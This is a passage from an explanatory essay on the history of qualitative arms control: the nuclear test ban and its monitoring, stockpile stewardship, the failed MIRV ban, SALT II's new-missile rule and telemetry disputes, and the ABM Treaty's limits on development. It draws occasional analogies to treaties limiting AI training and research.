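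The governments that wanted wider coverage had a serious argument. Atal Behari Vajpayee, soon to become India's prime minister, told a United Nations committee in October 1995 that using new technology to refine warheads after a ban would violate the ban's spirit. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín Bosch, saw a familiar pattern in which advanced countries give up a weapon or an activity they no longer need and then negotiate a treaty that forbids it to everyone else.

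India may have had another motive. American intelligence reported apparent test preparations in Rajasthan at the end of 1995, and a few weeks later India made its approval of the treaty conditional on a ten-year timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers were certain to refuse. Johnson thinks India was preparing an excuse to stay out. India blocked consensus in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. India carried out nuclear tests in May 1998. India's motives do not invalidate the objection, though, because Indonesia and Mexico raised the same concern and had no weapons programmes to protect.

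Nobody had a way to check compliance with a ban on simulation. From outside the building, a computer calculating the behaviour of a warhead looks the same as one calculating the weather. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal forbade Iran to simulate nuclear explosions, but Iran had already promised to have no nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers intended to keep theirs and needed some way to maintain them.

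### How the monitoring network works

A nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than a calculation on a computer. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world, which send their data to a centre in Vienna that all parties can use.

| Technology | Facilities | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Vibrations in the ground |
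| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough because sound travels very far through seawater. Only the radionuclide stations can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. An underground test may leak xenon, a gas that does not bind chemically to the surrounding rock. Some radioactive forms of xenon are strong evidence of recent fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei.

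The monitoring network's designers planned for it to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere, and it can detect considerably smaller ones in many regions. An explosion of one kiloton in hard rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan produces a seismic magnitude of about 4.5, and a tenth of a kiloton produces about 3.7, according to the constants seismologists published for the site. Explosions of a few tonnes are much harder to distinguish from small earthquakes and mining blasts, and distant stations effectively cannot detect an experiment that yields a few kilograms.

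A tester can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In 1966 American scientists exploded a 380-tonne device in a cavity that an earlier nuclear test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. At that ratio, a one-kiloton explosion would register as about 14 tonnes. Decoupling is difficult because the testers have to find or dig a suitable cavity without attracting attention and then keep radioactive gas from escaping.

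American scientists are still studying how to detect such tests. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment with American allegations that China has conducted decoupled nuclear tests.

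North Korea's nuclear tests have been the network's main trial. Only about 60% of the network was complete at the time of the first test, in October 2006, yet 20 stations detected the explosion, which yielded less than a kiloton. A station in northern Canada later picked up traces of xenon. After the second test, in 2009, seismic stations recorded a clear explosion but no station found radioactive gas, so the network could not prove on its own that the explosion had been nuclear. The stations detected all four later tests, the last in September 2017. These detections are good evidence that the network would detect an ordinary test, but weaker evidence that it would detect a carefully muffled one, because North Korea announced its tests and had no reason to hide them.

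On-site inspection was meant to deal with ambiguous cases. A party could base a request on the network's data or its own national technical means, but not on espionage. The inspection area could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, approval would require 30 votes, and inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. They could stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension, and could drill if 26 council members agreed. The procedure was largely a compromise between the United States, which had wanted inspections to be easy to start, and China, which had wanted tighter control.

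The test ban treaty's monitoring stations already operate under a provisional body in Vienna. But if they record something suspicious, nobody has a right under the treaty to inspect the site, because the treaty has not entered into force.

### How laboratories replaced test explosions

In 1994 the US government set up its stockpile stewardship programme, partly to persuade the weapons laboratories to move away from explosive testing. Scientists in the programme examine ageing warheads, study their materials and predict how they would perform. This is the main way to learn some of what an explosion would have revealed while complying with the test ban.

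Subcritical experiments study the first moments of a weapon's operation. In a bomb, chemical explosives squeeze plutonium until each fission causes, on average, more than one other. If every fission causes two more, a single fission grows to about 150 billion trillion in 77 doublings, which take less than a millionth of a second and release roughly a kiloton of energy. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use explosives and real plutonium but choose the amount or arrangement so that each fission causes, on average, less than one more. Any chain reaction dies out, and instruments record how the metal behaves under the shock. The results help scientists judge whether old plutonium will still work as designed.

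The legal line is the point where a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, but outsiders can see very little that shows whether an experiment has crossed it. If each fission caused two more, a hydronuclear experiment with a yield equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT would go through about 58 doublings. That experiment would be illegal and a subcritical one is legal, but crews could use similar tunnels, explosives and equipment for both. When the US Department of Energy announced in late 1995 that it would conduct subcritical experiments in Nevada, Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka complained in Geneva, and many delegates became less confident that the treaty would hold back new weapon designs. The first such experiment after the treaty's signature took place on 2 July 1997.

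Subcritical experiments stop before the nuclear energy release that matters most to a designer, but fusion lasers let scientists study some of the later physics. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal container, and the resulting X-rays crush a pellet of hydrogen fuel, much as the first stage of a hydrogen bomb compresses the second. In April 2025 one shot delivered about 2.1 megajoules of laser light and produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy. That equals the energy of two kilograms of TNT, slightly more than American officials had wanted to exempt from the ban in 1994. The nuclear powers do not regard such a shot as a nuclear explosion, so in practice "zero yield" has always allowed some release of nuclear energy.

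Scientists combine these measurements in supercomputer simulations. The program, called a weapons code, divides a warhead into a very large number of small cells and calculates how pressure, heat, radiation and neutrons move among them over time. Scientists cannot derive every quantity in the equations from theory, so they adjust some until the code reproduces the measured results of past explosions.

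This makes old test data valuable. Suppose a code predicts 100 kilotons for a past test that yielded 80. Scientists can adjust a constant to fix this, but several adjustments might give 80, and only some will be right for the next design. Scientists with hundreds of tests on record can rule out most of the wrong adjustments, while those with only six may match every test and still be badly wrong about a seventh design. Even a good code becomes less trustworthy as a design moves further from those its owner has tested.

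France's behaviour in 1995 is good evidence of this dependence. Its nuclear establishment feared that it could not build effective simulations without more explosions, and some officials said that three recent warheads still needed certification. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, then pledged to close its Pacific test site and accepted the ban. The tests collected data that France could not obtain under the ban, much as the American tests of large warheads had done before the 150-kiloton limit took effect.

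### How much improvement remains possible, and for whom

The United States has data from 1,030 nuclear tests, and Russia inherited the records of the Soviet Union's 715. France conducted 210 tests, and Britain and China 45 each. India, Pakistan and North Korea have data from only a few each. A test ban that applies equally to all these countries still favors those with large archives, because they can learn more from each new experiment and calculation. If a treaty forbade new AI training runs, a developer with detailed records of many past runs would have a similar advantage, since it could use those records to predict what the forbidden runs would produce.

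Non-explosive work also matters, and China has invested heavily in it. Evans cites a report that China conducted about 200 simulated blasts between September 2014 and December 2017, or around five a month. That number is a better measure of effort than of success, because a simulation's accuracy is limited by the data behind it.

The ban probably has the least effect on countries building a simple first bomb and on those with a large archive of test data. A country can build a simple first bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. A country with a large archive can keep old designs working for decades, make cautious changes to them, and fit them to more accurate missiles, which the treaty does not restrict. The United States is developing a new submarine warhead, the W93, and officials have said its nuclear parts will be based on designs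 the country has already tested.

The lack of test explosions severely handicaps the countries in between, which have a basic weapon and want a compact hydrogen bomb or another demanding design. Evans, who would like the law to cover laboratory work too, accepts that non-explosive methods cannot give full confidence in a genuinely new weapon. The treaty has therefore limited large departures from proven designs much more than small improvements. That is less than the preamble's promise to constrain qualitative improvement in general, but more than the 150-kiloton limit achieved, since designers could still test new warheads of most useful sizes under that limit.

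### Thirty years without entering into force

The treaty will take effect 180 days after 44 named countries have ratified it. All 44 took part in the Geneva conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, Russia and China insisted on a strict rule because they did not want to accept limits that India, Israel and Pakistan could escape. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, warned in July 1996 that governments which kept India on the list "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". The rule gives each of the 44 a veto. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 countries, and the prospect of it taking effect without the United States helped the Clinton administration win over the Senate.

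Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing as of December 2026. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. It remains a signatory. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. The first Trump administration stated in 2018 that it would not seek the Senate's approval again.

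Countries outside the group of nine continue to join. According to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026), Tonga's was the last ratification needed in the Pacific region, but the monitoring system is under financial strain. Many lawyers hold that until the treaty takes effect, countries that have signed it must avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, such as a test explosion. A government can escape that duty by announcing that it no longer intends to join.

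American officials have accused both Russia and China of very small secret tests. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said, without publishing evidence, that Russia had "probably" carried some out on Novaya Zemlya. In April 2020 the State Department raised similar concerns about China, pointing to digging and the use of explosive containment chambers at its Lop Nur site. The February 2026 accusation, that China had tested in 2020, was more specific. Russia and China deny the accusations. *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, states that every signatory is complying, but outsiders cannot verify this for explosions too small to detect.

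The military value of a secret test would depend on its size. A designer would learn little about a new hydrogen bomb from a test with a yield of a few kilograms, though it would break the zero-yield rule. The 2020 event in China would have been large enough for the kind of design work that Cochran and Paine described in 1995 if it was a muffled explosion. If it was an ordinary buried explosion, it would have been well below that size and might not have been nuclear. Inspectors at the site might have been able to determine which it was.

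In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that it already tests them constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought the order meant nuclear explosions, and others thought it meant missile flights. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. But Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, and President Putin told his officials to prepare proposals for a possible Russian test. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still warning in August 2026 that resuming tests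 could lead to reciprocal tests and an arms race.

The United States would have the most to lose if nuclear testing resumed. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the results to catch up. China has conducted 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so China would learn far more from ten further tests than the United States would.

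## Missile flight tests: the failure to ban multiple warheads and the SALT II rule on new types

The nuclear test bans left states free to improve their missiles, but new missiles need flight tests. Engineers can fire the motors on a stand, but only a flight shows whether the stages separate, whether the guidance system steers correctly under heavy acceleration, and whether the warhead survives re-entering the atmosphere at about seven kilometres a second. They need many flights to measure accuracy, since a single warhead may land close to its target by chance. SALT II, the Soviet-American treaty of 1979, treated a new missile's design as settled only after its 25th launch, or after the last launch before deployment if that came sooner.

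Missile flight tests are hard to hide. During the Cold War, each side used radar to track the other's test missiles and the objects they released. Each side also recorded the other's telemetry, the radio signals that carry measurements from a missile to its engineers. These signals usually filled 40 to 60 channels, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Both methods are national technical means, so a limit on flight tests need not depend on inspectors.

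### The chance to ban multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads on a small final stage. After the main motors burn out, that stage changes course slightly before each release so that the warheads fall on separate targets. Radar can follow these manoeuvres during a test, but once the missile is in its silo, the nose cone hides the number of warheads. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that American intelligence analysts concluded in July 1968 that they could detect MIRV flight tests but could not later tell a missile with MIRVs from one without.

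President Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in 1965 as a hedge against Soviet missile defences and a cheap way to add warheads. In January 1967, State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new kind of strategic weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, insisted that a ban on MIRV tests would need on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union rejected as too intrusive. The United States first tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. Arms talks were due to open that autumn, but Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia a few days after the test, and the talks did not begin until November 1969. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more over the following year.

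Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, wanted to ban MIRVs before those tests were finished. His plan, "Stop Where We Are", would also have banned mobile missiles and missile defences and frozen the number of missile launchers. His agency predicted that by 1978 the large Soviet SS-9 missile could carry eight warheads, so 400 of them could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at American silos. Smith warned that leaving some weapons outside a limit would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". President Nixon forbade him to offer the plan. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped MIRVs would restore the superiority the United States was losing in numbers of missiles.

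Senator Edward Brooke called for a moratorium on MIRV tests in April 1969, and in 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for his resolution to immediately suspend the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. In April 1970, negotiators in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) exchanged offers that did not match.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-testing MIRVs | Banned | Allowed |
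| Producing MIRVs | Allowed | Banned |
| Deploying MIRVs | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Under the American terms, the United States could have built and stored thousands of MIRVs, which it had already tested, while the Soviet Union could not have tested any. The Soviet terms would have allowed the Soviet Union to test until it caught up, and the United States would have had no reliable way to learn whether Soviet factories were making MIRVs.

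The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written by American officials, blamed the failure on the Soviet terms and said the United States had tried to limit testing and deployment, the stages easiest to verify. The notes were right that the Soviet offer was weak, but they left out the production loophole in the American one. Kieninger argues that Kissinger added the loophole and the demand for inspection so that the Soviet Union would refuse, which would satisfy Congress without endangering the programme. The advice available to the White House supports this view. Kissinger's own scientific advisers and an official advisory committee under John McCloy both thought that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors.

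A member of the American delegation recalled, in an interview held by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, that the delegation had asked to add a production ban to the offer and that Washington refused. Senior Soviet officials told the delegate they believed their government would have accepted a ban on tests, even though only the United States had tested a MIRV. The delegate thought the Soviet lag made a ban easier to verify, because the United States could infer from the absence of test flights that the Soviet Union had no working MIRV. Kissinger, however, believed the Soviet leaders were not ready to agree. The Soviet officials' opinion is second-hand, and the United States never made the offer that would have shown whether they were right.

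### After the tests succeeded

The United States completed its MIRV tests in the summer of 1970, and Kieninger thinks that a ban on flight tests alone then became unacceptable to the Soviet Union. Such a ban could earlier have kept a proven weapon out of both arsenals, but now it would restrain only the Soviet Union, which was behind. It would also be less useful for verification, because a country that has finished testing can put MIRVs in its silos without a conspicuous new series of flights. Its rival then needs inspectors to count the warheads under the nose cones. McCloy had warned Nixon in June 1970 that the two sides might be unable to negotiate a MIRV ban later if they left it out of the main package.

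The opportunity to ban multiple warheads lasted about two years from the first flight test, and the two delegations did not meet until fifteen months had passed. A limit on improvement has to take effect before the decisive test, because afterwards the leading side has the knowledge and the other side wants it. An agreement to stop research on a new AI method could face a much shorter deadline, since a single successful experiment may show that the method works.

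The first SALT agreements, signed in May 1972, capped missile launchers but not MIRVs or warheads, according to the U.S. Defense Department's official history. The United States kept its MIRVs even though the ABM Treaty, signed the same day, restricted the missile defences that had been a main argument for them. Kissinger told senators that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. By the White House's count, the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones 3,700.

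In March 1973, Kissinger told a colleague that having American MIRVs as good as the Soviet ones would not help, because it would still be "a first strike world". In May he asked Brezhnev to forgo testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the MIRVs it had already deployed. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

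The danger Kissinger saw depends on how many warheads each missile carries. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo, it uses up two single-warhead missiles for every missile it destroys. With ten warheads on each missile, it destroys five for every one it uses, so striking first looks more attractive to both sides. The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers, so an attacker would need about 211 ten-warhead missiles to aim two warheads at each. This is close to a late-1970s American estimate, quoted in Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), that 210 Soviet missiles could destroy about 90% of the American ICBM force. Podvig thinks the danger was overstated, because American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed most of the Soviet economy.

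### How SALT II defined a new missile

By 1979 both countries had hundreds of missiles with MIRVs, so SALT II capped the number of launchers for them. It also tried to slow the replacement of old missiles with better ones. The Carter administration first proposed a ban on all new types of ICBM, but the Soviet Union refused. The two countries settled on one new type each, so the United States could go ahead with its planned MX missile.

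The treaty, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, forbade each side to flight-test or deploy new types of ICBM, except for one "light" missile, meaning one no heavier than the Soviet SS-19. An ICBM counted as new if it differed from those flown by 1 May 1979 in number of stages or propellant type (solid or liquid), or by more than 5% in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is essentially the payload: the warheads, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

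Suppose a state has an old missile with the measurements below and is considering two redesigns. Both keep the same stages and propellant.

| | Old missile | Range allowed | Redesign A | Redesign B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 m | 19–21 m | 20.8 m | 20 m |
| Largest diameter | 2 m | 1.9–2.1 m | 2.08 m | 2 m |
| Launch-weight | 50 tonnes | 47.5–52.5 tonnes | 52 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 950–1,050 kg | 1,040 kg | 1,060 kg |
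| Typical miss distance | 800 m | No limit | 400 m | 800 m |
| Status under the treaty | | | Existing type | New type |

The treaty would count Redesign B as a new missile because it carries 6% more payload, though it is otherwise the same. It would count Redesign A as a modification, even though halving the miss distance makes it a far better weapon against buried silos. The negotiators had listed dimensions and weights that the other side could estimate during test flights, so engineers could stay within 5% on those and work on guidance instead. A rule that defined a new AI model by its size or training compute would likewise leave algorithmic progress unrestricted.

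The drafters anticipated some evasions. They measured every change against the missiles of 1979, so a state could not enlarge a missile by 4% five times and end up with one nearly 22% larger. They also worried that a state might test a missile with one small warhead and later add more. To prevent this, if an existing type of missile carried a single warhead and an aiming device, the warhead had to weigh at least half the throw-weight. With a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, a 500-kilogram warhead and its aiming device leave less than 500 kilograms, too little for a second warhead of the same weight.

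The rule on new types did not cover missiles on submarines. It also applied only once a new missile first flew, so either side could design as many as it liked. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American negotiating team, later called the rule "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that the United States had wanted.

### Whether the SS-25 was new

The United States never ratified SALT II, but both it and the Soviet Union said they would observe the treaty. In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, which carried several warheads, and declared it its one new type. In early 1983 it began testing the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile with a single warhead. Soviet officials described the SS-25 as a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s.

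The Washington Post reported that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's. According to FAS's *RT-2PM*, the Americans claimed it was twice as great. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, answered that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, found this argument slightly plausible, and considered the treaty clear on this point but the evidence unclear. The Soviet Union had deployed few SS-13s, and American intelligence reportedly knew less about them than about more important missiles.

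The size of the alleged increase makes the Soviet explanation harder to believe. For a real increase of 5% to look like 50%, the Americans would have had to put the SS-13's throw-weight about 16% too low and the SS-25's about 20% too high. Errors that large were possible, especially for the older missile, but both would have had to be in the direction that supported the accusation. The American government was cautious at first. A White House fact sheet held by the Reagan Library (1984) called the SS-25 a "probable violation" and the evidence "somewhat ambiguous". It added that the Soviet explanation would imply another violation, because in the one test with usable data the warhead weighed less than half the throw-weight, which the treaty forbade for a modified SS-13.

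Neither government changed its position. In June 1985 the Soviet news agency TASS insisted that no second new type existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. That month President Reagan called the violation irreversible and reserved the right to build a second new American type. The Pentagon estimated that the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s by June 1986.

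The SS-25 was arguably the less dangerous of the two new Soviet missiles. It could not attack several silos at once, and because it was mobile, it was hard to destroy in a surprise attack. But the 5% rule did not depend on whether a new missile made a first strike more tempting, so the multiple-warhead SS-24 was legal and the dispute was over the SS-25. The United States was also developing a small single-warhead missile, the Midgetman, which would have been its second new type. American officials said, correctly, that developing it was legal because it was far from its first flight.

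### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

American analysts depended on telemetry to estimate throw-weight. Roughly, the combined mass of a missile stage and its payload is the thrust divided by the acceleration it produces. If a final stage has a thrust of 100,000 newtons and accelerates at 50 metres per second squared, the combined mass is 2,000 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for 1,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is the other 1,000. A 5% error in the thrust would change the total by 100 kilograms and the estimated throw-weight by 10%, twice the margin in the treaty. Checking the 5% rule therefore required very good data, and the side conducting a test could deny its rival that data by encrypting its telemetry.

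The Soviet Union had encoded some telemetry channels since the mid-1970s. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* recounts that in December 1978 it encrypted data from a test of the SS-18, its heaviest missile, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was in talks on SALT. For several years American negotiators could not object openly because their government had forbidden them even to mention telemetry, since discussing it might reveal what American receivers could pick up. A Soviet negotiator finally raised the subject.

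SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where doing so "impedes verification of compliance", but it did not specify which measurements had to remain readable. Miller explains that both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more specific rule would have required the United States to disclose its intelligence capabilities. The need to keep those capabilities secret also made the rule hard to enforce. When the United States protested a sharp increase in Soviet encryption around 1981, the Soviet Union asked for more specific charges, which could have revealed the same capabilities.

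*Violating SALT*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, claimed that more than 90% of the SS-25's test data was encrypted. In February 1987 Reagan called Soviet encryption of missile telemetry "almost total" in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the U.S. State Department. Both claims come from the accusing side, but Miller, who criticised many of the administration's other charges, also had little doubt that encryption had increased. The Soviet government maintained that its encryption was within the permitted range. Earle suspected that Soviet officials had encrypted more after the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty.

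The two countries had a joint body for such disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had settled American suspicions about new missile silos by providing information about them. But the Soviet Union would not discuss SALT II complaints in the commission while the United States refused to ratify the treaty, so the two sides never agreed on how much encryption the treaty allowed. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe SALT II, giving Soviet violations as his main reason. The United States exceeded the treaty's limits that November, when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles.

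The same questions came up in negotiations for START, the strategic arms treaty signed in 1991. The American negotiator Edward Rowny recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets at first refused to exchange telemetry data or to include throw-weight in the definition of a new type. The final treaty provided for the exchange of telemetry recordings. The U.S. State Department's *Telemetry Protocol* shows that the tapes had to come with details of how the data were encoded, unless the recordings were encrypted, and with explanations, where possible, for any gaps. A side that received the tapes could check a missile's performance without revealing which signals it could intercept.

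## The ABM Treaty's ban on developing new missile defences

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not even to develop certain kinds of missile defence. SALT II, signed seven years later, had a weaker rule on new missiles, which took effect only when a missile flew. An ABM system detects, tracks and destroys incoming missiles or warheads before they land. In 1972 this meant radars, launchers and interceptor missiles. The treaty set a quantitative limit by capping the number of launchers and interceptors, and a qualitative limit by banning work on defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. It lasted almost thirty years, and for much of the 1980s the two governments disagreed about what the ban covered.

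### Why each side agreed to stay vulnerable

A missile defence can look threatening because it would work best after its owner had struck first. Suppose two rivals have 2,000 warheads each, and one also has 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead. If the undefended side launches all its warheads, 1,900 get through, so the interceptors hardly matter. But if the defended side strikes first and destroys all but 150 of its rival's warheads, the same interceptors cut the retaliation from 150 warheads to 50. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, describes the treaty as an attempt to preserve mutual deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards.

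No defence of the 1960s came close to that standard. The Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow, but a large attack could have overwhelmed them. Military planners worried more about the next decade's defences, because they had to decide years in advance how many missiles to build. American intelligence reportedly expected the Soviet Union to have 8,000 to 10,000 ABM launchers by 1980. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, recalled that the US government had considered expanding its arsenal to 40,000 or 50,000 warheads to get through such defences.

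Soviet leaders had reason to fear a different future, in which the United States invented new kinds of defence. Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, reports that John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, thought the Soviet Union was better at producing existing technology in large numbers, while the United States was better at inventing defences based on new physical principles, such as lasers. A treaty that limited numbers but not invention would therefore have favoured the United States.

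The United States and the Soviet Union took five years to agree. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, resisted President Johnson's case for limiting missile defences. By the time talks began in November 1969, both sides wanted strict limits. According to the nonprofit NTI, the United States proposed in 1970 that each side defend only its capital, then tried to back out after the Soviet Union accepted. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on defences alone, but the United States also insisted on at least some limit on offensive missiles. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty and a separate agreement limiting offensive missiles on 26 May 1972, and the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

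### What the treaty restricted

The ABM Treaty (1972) allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota in 1975 but soon shut it down because it decided that so little protection was not worth the running costs.

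In Article V, each side agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that were "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based". These systems threatened the treaty because they shortened breakout time, the time a state would need, after abandoning a limit, to gain the capability the limit was meant to prevent. A fixed nationwide defence needed large radars, which took years to build in view of satellites. A state that had already tested a mobile system could deploy it around the country much faster. The article also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, since either would have multiplied the firepower of the 100 permitted launchers.

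The negotiators attached shared interpretations to the treaty, printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). One of them limited phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. A radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million, with exceptions for purposes such as early warning and tracking objects in space. A radar that emitted 30,000 watts from a 100-square-metre antenna would be at the limit. New early-warning radars could be more powerful, but they had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

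Article VI closed off a substitute route, a permitted way of gaining the improvement that a limit was meant to prevent. The treaty did not restrict anti-aircraft missiles, so a state might have improved them until they could stop ballistic missiles too. The article forbade both sides to give other equipment that ability or to test it "in an ABM mode". In April 1972 the American delegation said it would count an interceptor as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it flew against a target that followed the path of a long-range ballistic missile, or to an altitude where no aircraft would be. It would count a radar if the radar measured such a target during re-entry. The other side had some chance of observing these events, so a dispute need not depend on what the designers had intended. But the Soviet Union had not agreed to the American definition, and the two governments had to negotiate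 agreed versions in 1978 and 1985.

Agreed Statement D said that if either side created ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two governments would discuss specific limits on them and amend the treaty to include those limits. The negotiators were thinking of devices such as lasers. The statement later became central to the dispute over what the treaty allowed.

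### The line at the laboratory door

The treaty did not define "develop". The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) quotes the definition that Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1972. Smith said the ban on development would begin when "field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model". A breadboard model is a rough working version that engineers build to check whether a design works. Under this definition, scientists could study a space-based laser, build parts of it and test them indoors, but they could not field-test a working model.

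This was the treaty's line between laboratory research, which it permitted, and development or testing, which it banned. Smith put the line there because neither side could have verified a ban on laboratory work, which national technical means could not observe. Soviet negotiators implicitly accepted this meaning, but nobody asked them to sign a formal definition. The record of Soviet agreement is slightly clearer on mobile systems. In January 1972 the Americans asked whether the Soviet side agreed that the ban ruled out any launcher or radar that was not of a permanent fixed type. In April the Soviet delegation replied that there was a "general common understanding" on the matter.

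A laser at Sary Shagan, the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan, later showed how hard it was to judge laboratory work from outside. American intelligence had correctly identified a laser laboratory there, but could not settle what its lasers could do without a visit. The Pentagon believed the laser could attack satellites, although the CIA reportedly had doubts. The building drew five megawatts of electricity and had a large mirror system for aiming a beam. In July 1989 Soviet officials let a group of Americans inside, where they found a 20-kilowatt laser and a second device that combined nineteen five-watt beams. The largest American weapon laser was about 100 times as powerful as the 20-kilowatt laser.

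The line worked best for equipment that had to be tested outdoors. An interceptor must fly and a space-based sensor must go into orbit, and other countries can observe both. AI research has no equivalent step, since an experimental model and a finished one can run on the same chips in the same building.

### The 1985 reinterpretation

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars. Its planners wanted to attack Soviet missiles just after launch, then the warheads as they coasted through space and as they re-entered the atmosphere. Every version under serious consideration put some components in orbit, and Article V banned developing and testing such components as well as deploying them.

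On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted the testing and development of defences based on new physical concepts. A group of officials he chaired had adopted this view two days earlier. Congress and the European allies protested, and Secretary of State George Shultz reportedly hinted that he might resign. On 14 October Shultz announced a compromise in which the administration called the new reading "fully justified" but would keep to the old one for the time being.

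The timing puzzled Irish, since no SDI project would leave the research stage until the early 1990s. He suggested that the Pentagon wanted to stop Reagan from reaffirming the old reading at his summit with Gorbachev that November. In a letter leaked to the press, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had urged Reagan to reject any agreement that held SDI to that reading.

The two readings had a great deal in common, as Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, shows.

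| Kind of defence | Research | Development and field testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, 1972 technology | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Allowed at one site, within the limits |
| Fixed on land, new physical principles | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Banned unless both sides amend the treaty |
| Mobile or in space, 1972 technology | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
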